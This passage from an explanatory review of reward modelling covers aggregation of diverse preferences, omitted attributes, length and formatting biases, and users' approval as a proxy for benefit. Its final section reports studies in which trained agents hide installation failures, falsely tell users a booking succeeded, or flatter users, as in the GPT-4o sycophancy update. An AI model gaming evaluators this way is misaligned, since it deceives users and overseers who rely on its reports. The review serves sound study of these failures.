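when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for larger values.

In the proof's example, β is 5 and one special response is worth 1 to about 2.5% of users and 0 to everyone else. Every other response is worth 0.01 to the majority and 0 to the 2.5%. The 2.5% choose the special response 99% of the time, and the majority choose it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special response is about 2.5 times as valuable on average as any other, but no amount of comparison data will reveal which one it is.

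This example also shows a weakness of measuring loss by a ratio. The special response gives an average benefit of 0.025 and the others give about 0.01, so the policy loses about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distortion is large partly because nearly everyone gets very little benefit under any policy.

Standard training does worse than the unavoidable minimum. Without a KL limit, the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion is then at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above.

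### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a contest between policies, and works roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a pairwise preference model.
2. Two copies of the policy each write a response to the same prompt.
3. The preference model gives each response's chance of winning.
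4. Training makes the likely winners more common, within the KL limit.
5. The updated policy plays against itself again, until no other policy within the KL limit would win more than half of its contests against it.

The end point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If one response beats every other by a majority and the KL limit allows it, the policy always gives that response. If preferences form a cycle, the policy chooses at random among the responses in the cycle.

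The guarantee follows in two steps. By construction, the final policy wins at least half of its contests against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average benefit. Gölz and colleagues then use the fact that the logistic curve lies between two straight lines to show that, for any policies P and Q with average benefits U(P) and U(Q),

P's win rate against Q − ½ ≤ β · ( U(P)/4 − ℓ · U(Q) ), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

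If P is the Nash policy and Q the best one, the left side is at least zero, so U(Q)/U(P) is at most 1/(4ℓ). This bound equals the unavoidable loss given above, and it holds for any population, KL limit or choice of pairs to compare. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of at most 2.34, so the Nash policy provides at least 43% of the best achievable benefit.

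But Nash learning doesn't always make a better choice than standard training, even though its worst-case guarantee is better. In the example with two groups and a β of 50, A beats B by 60 to 40, so Nash learning picks A too. In the summary example, it picks the long summary, which is the last choice of 45% of people, while standard training picks the compromise. Developers should not expect Nash learning to protect minorities.

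### Standard training under a KL limit

With a KL limit, standard training can do far worse, because the policy may have to choose between responses that annotators rarely compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three responses, and these numbers fit it with β at 5:

| | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
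| Response X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Response Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Response Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose Z appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as X or Y. Nearly all the evidence about X and Y then comes from comparisons with Z, which both usually lose. Y wins 3.6% of these and X wins 3.2%, because the few people who love Y choose it almost every time. So Y gets a slightly higher score than X, although X would beat Y 71% of the time. If the starting policy almost never writes Z, the KL limit prevents it from learning to do so, and the choice is between X and Y. A policy that always writes X delivers more than six times the benefit of one that always writes Y. With β at 10 and a much smaller minority, the ratio can exceed 600. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the ratio has no upper limit if the developer can choose which responses to pair.

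Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting policy writes. They analyse a version of standard training that cuts off extreme rewards. In a representative case, its worst distortion is roughly proportional to β times a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, it is proportional to β alone, as it is for the best possible method. A developer can keep the mismatch small by having the starting policy write the responses that annotators compare, which gives more protection against this loss than reusing comparisons of other models' responses.

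### What the worst cases show about ordinary use

These theorems establish what a developer can promise without knowing anything about the users. They don't show how much benefit ordinary users lose, because each theorem is about the most damaging population possible. They also assume that every user follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and they cover one prompt at a time, which leaves out the errors a reward model makes on new prompts.

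The exponential case requires several unlikely conditions at once. In the example above, the fitted scores of X and Y differ by only about 0.03. With λ, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.1, the policy would write Y only about 1.4 times as often as X, provided Z stayed negligible. For the policy to write Y almost every time, the KL penalty would have to be much weaker, and Z would have to be so rare that the policy still almost never wrote it. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers concludes that standard training does not usually break down merely because users differ.

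Shirali and colleagues found a less extreme loss when they relabelled an Anthropic dataset as if it came from three equally common types of user, one preferring long responses, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, while a reward model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The user types were invented and differed only about length, so the result is weak evidence about disagreements over politics or health.

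The same mathematics applies to public rankings of chatbots. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena pools votes from people with very different tasks and compares new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. The top-ranked chatbot might therefore not be the most useful on average, though nobody has measured how far off the ranking is.

### What it takes to identify types of user

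Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which types of user exist and how common they are, but one is not. This requires assumptions about how preferences depend on known features of the responses, because without them two choices provide little information about anyone.

Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of choices for a more modest purpose. They train a model to predict the chance that one person makes two given choices, and from this they estimate how much the gap between two responses varies across people. The estimate goes into a correction:

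average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gap

Here σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Ordinary fitting uses only the first term on the right, as if everyone had the average gap. The flat ends of the curve understate strong preferences, and the second term partly corrects for this. The approximation works best when people don't differ too much. The data need only show which choices came from the same person, not who that person was.

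If one person of every type judges every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly, but doing so can waste most of the data. In the earlier example, with β at 50, a user from the first group slightly prefers A and chooses B by mistake 0.7% of the time. A user from the second group strongly prefers B and practically never chooses A. When the two agree, they almost always agree on B, because the user with the weaker preference makes more mistakes. Their agreements therefore show whose preference is stronger, but they would agree on only about 7 comparisons in 1,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such data and reaches the right answer must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires training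 and storing all the models.

Response times might also show how strongly people care, since people tend to choose faster when the difference is large. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. They prove that using choices alone can leave a permanent error, which adding response times removes. However, the proof concerns a simple one-layer model. Under the same assumptions, fitting Bradley–Terry separately to enough varied choices from that person would recover their reward function without response times. Response times are more useful when there are few choices, but a slow choice may only mean that the response was long or the annotator was distracted.

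### Scores with a spread

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can still look for signs that one score is not enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

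where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike gets a wide spread. A second version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps with nothing in between.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and hid which was which. With the simpler version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop correctly indicated that something important was missing from the combined data.

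They also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Ranking responses by the average scores of the two distributional models did worse, at 31% and 32%. Ranking them by a pessimistic score, at the bottom 1% of each range, reduced the figures to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was then about 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

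These models need no extra data, so they are an easy way to flag responses that people may disagree about. They cannot show why a response has a wide spread of scores, for the same reason that anonymous votes cannot distinguish wavering from lasting disagreement. Pessimistic scoring suited this test because one set of annotators was looking for harm, but it would also penalise an accurate answer that a minority dislikes.

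### A policy for each group

If the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the chatbot can respond differently to each group. When groups don't overlap, the developer can train on each one separately. But someone may be young, a parent and an expert, and 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with almost no data.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid splitting the data in this way. Their method keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policies of all the user's groups and gives more weight to those that would have done better than the mixture. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If a group's members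 share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups that included everyone, and others based on age, expertise and working from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured benefit from the ratings of people outside it. The average distortion for the worst-off group was:

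| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 |
| No training (all four coffees equally often) | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm, treating everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Training one policy for everyone raised the average benefit but left the worst-off group with less than a random coffee would have given it. This is good evidence from real tastes that pooling can harm a group. The study may overstate the typical gain from using groups, because the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. It also did not include standard training with a reward model.

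The error in the guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from the group, so reaching the same error for a group with 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons overall as for the whole population. The coffee study was far too small for the guarantee to mean much, though the method did much better in practice than the guarantee required. With about 3,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the formula limits the average margin of defeat against the best rival policy to 0.85 for the whole population, where 1 means losing every time. It gives no useful limit for any group smaller than about three quarters of users.

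The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use. In the example of responses A and B, giving each group its favourite instead of giving everyone B raises the average benefit from 0.70 to 0.76. But if the developer misclassifies more than 13% of users in each group, giving everyone B is better. Almost all of the loss from misclassification falls on the smaller group, because the benefit to its misclassified members drops from 1 to 0, compared with a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 in the larger group.

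Even a correct label may not help if it is only weakly related to what a person wants. In the study by Li and colleagues, personal traits explained very little of how people rated harmful prompts, so a chatbot that used such labels to decide how to answer borderline requests would be acting on a stereotype. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group labels are unrelated to preferences, knowing them does not improve the worst case.

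### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models avoid group labels by learning from each user's own choices. Learning a whole reward model from one person would take far too many comparisons, so most methods share part of it. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses the common design, in which all users share a set of learned features and each has personal weights:

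reward for user i = w_i1 · feature 1 + w_i2 · feature 2 + …

One user might put a high weight on brevity and another on detail. The data must record which user made each choice, and a new user has to make some choices before the chatbot can adapt.

Kang proves that this design learns efficiently only if users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. If nobody in the data cares about humour, for example, their choices can't teach the model which responses are funny. If the users are diverse enough, the total benefit lost while learning stays below a fixed limit, however long the chatbot is in use. Otherwise, the loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions, which may still be slow. The proof assumes a fixed set of users, each with one response clearly better than the rest, so it applies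 best to clear-cut preferences.

Evidence that personal models work better in practice is mixed. Kang cites studies in which they beat a shared model, and another in which shared models often matched or exceeded them, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting chatbot. Having little data from each user may be part of the reason. A personal model trained on 20 choices from an inconsistent user can easily fit random variation instead of the user's preferences, while a shared model averages over thousands of people.

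Personal models would largely remove the incentive to misreport, since a user's choices would mainly affect that user's own chatbot. But they would also remove the safeguard of pooling, which dilutes a preference for flattery if only one user in ten has it. A personal model would learn that preference accurately, so someone who likes to hear that a mistaken belief is right would get a chatbot that agrees more and more often. The model would still pass a test of predictive accuracy, because it predicts that person's choices correctly.

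### A shared standard or a personal one

The argument for personalisation is strongest when people want different things and nobody else is affected. If half of users value only response A and half value only B, any fixed policy shared by all users gives an average benefit of half the maximum, whatever voting rule is used to choose it. If each user's preference is known, a personalised policy can give everyone the maximum. Tone, length and level of detail are the obvious candidates for personalisation, and a user can usually correct a wrong guess about them in one sentence.

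A developer who can't tell users apart has to use a shared policy. Shirali and colleagues argue that a shared policy may also be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Whether a drug dose is safe does not depend on which answer the patient prefers. When a user asks for help harming someone, none of these methods takes the potential victim's preferences into account. A shared policy is also easier to check, because testers can examine one policy instead of millions of variants.

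A developer who chooses a shared standard must still decide whose benefit it should serve, and comparison data limit the options. Comparisons show only the gaps between one person's scores, so a rule such as "help whoever is worst off" has no definite meaning unless the developer assumes some way to compare people. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. They favour equal weights, but say that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight and that this choice is a social question rather than a purely technical one.

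A shared policy can sometimes serve different people without a stored profile. The college chatbot could ask students about their family's income before deciding whether to discuss the Pell Grant. The answer would then be in the prompt, and the reward model could use it. For this to work, the developer would need comparisons of conversations that include such answers, judged by people who understand what the grant is worth to a student who qualifies.

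## Leaving out things that people care about

Most omissions do no harm, although a chatbot that advises on college costs does need to know the student's family income. Anything that adds the same amount to both responses' scores cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, users of a chat app care about its price and whether they can read its typeface, but a reward model can ignore both without misranking anything if they are the same for every response.

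Omitting a feature is also harmless if it rises and falls with something the score includes. Suppose the true value of a response is a + b, and the score depends only on a. If b is always half of a, the true value is 1.5a, and ranking by a gives the right order. But the link can hold among the responses that annotators compared and then break during training. Answers that cite sources may be more accurate until training rewards citations and the policy learns to add them to every answer. Picking the best of 16 responses is less likely to break the link, because the starting policy wrote all 16.

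### When the omitted good competes with the included one

Leaving out a feature does more damage when it competes with an included one for something scarce. In a 300-word answer about a medicine, every sentence of reassurance takes the place of a sentence about side effects. Let a and b be the amounts of two such goods, with a + b = 10. The true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The score depends only on a.

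| a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the policy starts at a = 2, raising a helps users at first, because a is the good they are short of. True value peaks at a = 5. After that, each increase in a harms users more than it helps them, and beyond a = 8 they are worse off than they were before training. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice when true value starts to fall.

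Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources stop all of them from growing at once. The score depends on only some of the attributes, and an optimiser raises it as far as it will go. Whichever attributes the score includes, the true value ends up below any level u that we care to name, if two conditions hold:

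- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u.

The first condition fails if the attributes trade off at a constant rate. If the true value in the example were a + b, every way of dividing the 10 units would be worth 10, and ignoring b would lose no value. The condition typically holds when each extra unit put into an attribute adds less value than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

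The example with square roots fails the second condition, because b can't fall below 0 and the true value can't fall below 3.16. Harm can be unlimited only if b can go negative, as the accuracy of medical advice does when the advice is dangerously wrong. If the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), still with a + b = 10, it is about −0.01 when a and b are both 5, −1 when b is 0, and −148 when b is −5. Leaving humour out of a score is therefore much safer than leaving out accuracy, because humour can't fall below zero.

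The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate how value changes along the way with a site that recommends content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The highest possible true value is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimising a score that includes only two attributes pushes those two towards 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1 if the others fall to zero. The site starts with high diversity and well-being, and in the simulations true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the score included.

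### Holding things fixed, or changing the score

One remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing any omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in a suitably chosen score is then a gain in true value. In the square-root example, however, this prevents all improvement, because the starting point of a = 2 and b = 8 already uses the whole budget and a can't rise unless b falls. The remedy also requires a way to protect things that nobody has listed. A KL limit is a rough substitute, but it doesn't protect any attribute in particular.

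Another remedy is to have a person check the results at regular intervals and either replace the score or stop the optimiser. This is not guaranteed to work if the optimiser can destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a before the first check. It works if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the checks. At each check, the person bases the score on the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At a = 2, extra a adds about 0.35 of value per unit and extra b about 0.18, so the score should reward a. At a = 5, both add about 0.22, and the person should stop the optimiser because no better result is possible.

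With more attributes, this procedure can stall before it reaches the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies avoids this. At each check, the person scores only the attributes that currently add the most and the least value, and holds all the others fixed, so that resources move from where they do the least good to where they do the most. (All these results assume that true value has diminishing returns and that the limits on resources have a similarly regular shape.)

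For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. This helps only if annotators notice what the responses now rarely include. If two reassuring answers about a medicine both omit side effects, an annotator can't express a preference for a warning by choosing between them.

### What fills the gaps in preference data

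In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute has no effect on the score. A real reward model, however, must score every response, including kinds that annotators never compared. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of the next word. What the language model learned earlier can therefore determine the score when the comparisons don't.

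Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared how each reward model ranked one-word answers from a psychologists' dictionary of words related to agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends").

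Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

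The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before any training to follow instructions. To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000.

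Even that may not be enough in other cases. Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities. These figures cover only two dimensions of value.

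Christian and colleagues scored very short answers and did not train chatbots against these reward models, so the effect on ordinary conversations is unknown. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, but a developer who picks Llama over Gemma for its speed or licence may also be choosing between values on which no annotator expressed a view. A developer can look for such cases by training reward models from two different language models on the same comparisons. Where the two reward models disagree, the comparisons probably didn't settle the question.

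### Length and formatting as stand-ins for quality

Comparisons can also train a reward model to favor length instead of thoroughness. Annotators who prefer thorough answers tend to pick longer ones, so a model that scores longer answers higher will predict many of their choices. The paper *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks among the other misleading features that reward models rely on.

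A reward model can learn such a bias from very little data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added two kinds of misleading examples to a clean dataset. In 0.7% of the pairs, a response in bold beat the same response without bold, and in 1.4%, a response formatted as a list beat the same response without the list. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on this data preferred bold responses 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, when 50% would have been right. This is probably because no other pairs differed only in formatting, so nothing else in the data contradicted the misleading examples.

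Length is harder to deal with, because people sometimes do want a longer answer. One way to separate length from what people actually prefer is to look at cases where the two conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this with Arena votes, keeping pairs in which the voter rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

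Another way to test for length bias is to hold correctness fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise or padded, averaging about 171 or 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias, were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was padded.

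The same reward models undervalued expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Correcting reward scores for length with a simple formula can leave them biased among responses to the same prompt. This matters because a chatbot's users only get responses to their own prompts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that adjusts scores so that they no longer rise with length. Across responses to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, longer responses now tended to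 get lower adjusted scores from all four newer reward models, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that penalising length in training can make other qualities worse. They trained a small Llama chatbot using a leading reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy didn't change during training.

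Their explanation is that hedges take up words and already lowered the reward model's score, so they were among the first things the policy cut. As in the two-good example, the penalty tightened the budget, and the policy saved words on something that didn't raise its score. Having less room to work out an answer may also have hurt accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a real fix from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, so a developer has to examine what the trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published studies of such fixes, and none reported enough evidence to tell which kind it had.

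Explicitly adding the missing features to the reward model is also only a partial solution. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. On an Anthropic dataset, this improved how well the models' scores separated chosen from rejected responses, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra inputs make the models better at predicting what annotators chose, including any long answers they chose out of habit.

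### Preferences as a stand-in for values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model would leave out much of what people value even if it had none of these biases and predicted their considered choices perfectly. The paper calls preference a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. Honesty, health and beauty are thick concepts, which describe a thing as well as praising it. On this view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of the preferences alone gives little guidance on what they would want in a new situation.

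Suppose two annotators compare drafts of a letter of complaint and both pick the polite one, the first because it is more likely to get a refund and the second because they think rudeness is wrong. Their choices are identical, so a reward model learns the same thing from both. But if the next letter is to a company that responds only to threats, only the first annotator will want a threatening letter.

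Some options also can't be ranked. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly cheaper flight, would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. No pair of scores can represent this, because unequal scores make one option better, and equal scores imply that the cheaper flight would settle the choice. A plain "no preference" box would not distinguish this case from a tie.

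Preferences also leave out roles and norms. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but their enjoyment is poor evidence that the chatbot should do it. Tan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would negotiate. A general-purpose chatbot would have to meet the standard of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, and refuses to help harm others.

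*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a Google researcher, examines how far current research ignores this question. Of the 94 papers it covers on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 9% based them on principles. In 91% of the papers, the researchers did not identify a specific group whose values the AI should follow.

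The 82% figure probably overstates how common the practice is in alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published up to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works closely tied to learning from human feedback, and researchers who cite such work are likely to use preferences. The classifications also vary in reliability, since pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all.

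The best defence of using preferences is that aiming at values directly requires someone to list the values, define them and weigh them against each other. That person can then overrule users in the name of values the users never chose. Choosing between two responses requires no such authority. People who disagree about why politeness matters can both pick the polite letter, and anyone can check a reward model's predictions against new choices. Richer concepts are also harder to apply consistently. Even Smart and colleagues, who wrote the definitions, agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

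Tan and colleagues accept part of this defence. They value scores because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and of little help with new choices. They also consider a single score reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward model for a shopping assistant is therefore much easier to defend than one for a companion that someone consults for years about work, family and health.

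Relying on preferences doesn't keep the developer neutral, because the developer still chooses the question, the annotators and the responses to compare. Weighing one person's preferences against another's also takes an assumption that can't be derived from their choices. People adapt their wishes to what they have been able to get, so satisfying those wishes can entrench a bad situation. A standard can be negotiated instead of imposed, but the people who negotiate it would still have to agree on how to apply it.

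Both approaches need people's judgements as data. Tan and colleagues point out that annotators often already judge whether a response meets a standard, such as following the instructions or being harmless, even when developers call these judgements preferences. The wording of the question therefore matters. When a user asks for a copyrighted story, "Which response would you enjoy more?" and "Which response should a good assistant give?" may have different answers, and a model trained on a dataset that mixes the two questions will not learn to answer either.

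Developers can also record reasons along with choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model judges that write a critique of two responses before picking one. Typically 20% to 30% of the judges' correct picks came with a flawed critique. One judge picked the better of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually accurate, although a person had marked the worse one down for historical errors. With only two options, a judge can often pick correctly for the wrong reason, and training that rewards only the pick reinforces that reason too.

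Wang and colleagues therefore gave judges an extra reward when the main points of their critique matched those of a critique written by a person. In tests with two small models, this led to more accurate picks than rewarding the pick alone. Written critiques are expensive, so they trained another model to predict the extra reward where no human critique existed, and the results were comparable. One limitation bears on the dispute about values: the method treats one person's critique as the correct one, so a judge that reaches the same verdict for a different but equally good reason may lose the extra reward.

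## Taking users' approval as a sign of benefit

A written critique gives a developer some idea of why a person preferred a response. Users of a deployed chatbot rarely explain themselves, and often their only feedback is a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A developer who trains on these clicks usually hopes to make users better off. Approval is good evidence of benefit only if three assumptions hold:

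- The person judging can see what matters. Someone who approves of the reply "Your flight is booked" usually can't see whether the booking went through.
- Liking a response now means being better off later. Praise for a weak business plan is pleasant to read, but a user who acts on it may lose money.
- The person's preferences stay fixed while the chatbot talks to them. If the chatbot can change what users want, it can win approval by making them easier to please.

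### Work that the judge cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened, averages the value of the possibilities according to that belief, and then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting a reward model to these choices in the usual way recovers how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator, which may differ from how good it is.

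In one example, an AI agent has to install software, and the evaluator reads the log. The log shows a success message if the installation works and an error if it fails, but the agent can turn off error messages. If the log shows neither, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose a success is worth 3 points, not trying 0, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair. The installation works half the time, so trying with errors left on is worth 0.5 on average, and trying with errors switched off is worth −0.5. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 25% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure rather than no attempt, a silent log looks worth −1. Switching errors off then appears to be worth 1.0 on average, and training teaches the agent to switch them off. To prevent this, the evaluator would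 have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

Lang and colleagues prove that something of this kind must happen whenever the policy that looks best isn't the best. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a truly best policy. It must therefore increase the evaluator's overestimates, reduce the underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, though it doesn't require any intent from the agent. They call the second overjustification when it lowers true value. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

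A developer who knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of two installation tasks. Training that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three of the four, though they attribute one of those to luck, and ordinary training found it in none. Even when the beliefs are known exactly, the evaluator's choices leave some information out. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the developer can't tell from those choices how much the evaluator would mind the agent doing so.

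Nobody can write down what an evaluator believes about every detail of a long task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a smaller set of features that people care about. Their example is an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could interpret the approval as approval of grasping the ball. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent such beliefs, but their work is theoretical. A simpler option, which Lang and colleagues mention, is to combine easy judgements of what is visible with some more laborious ones based on the full record.

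The same failure has appeared in a language model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small Llama chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

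### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can recognize flattery and still reward it, which probably contributed to the failure of the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, the offline tests and a small A/B test, which gave different users different versions of the model, had both produced good results. OpenAI judges A/B tests by the same clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These also mostly measure approval, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning it.

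Some expert testers had doubts, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched despite these doubts because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

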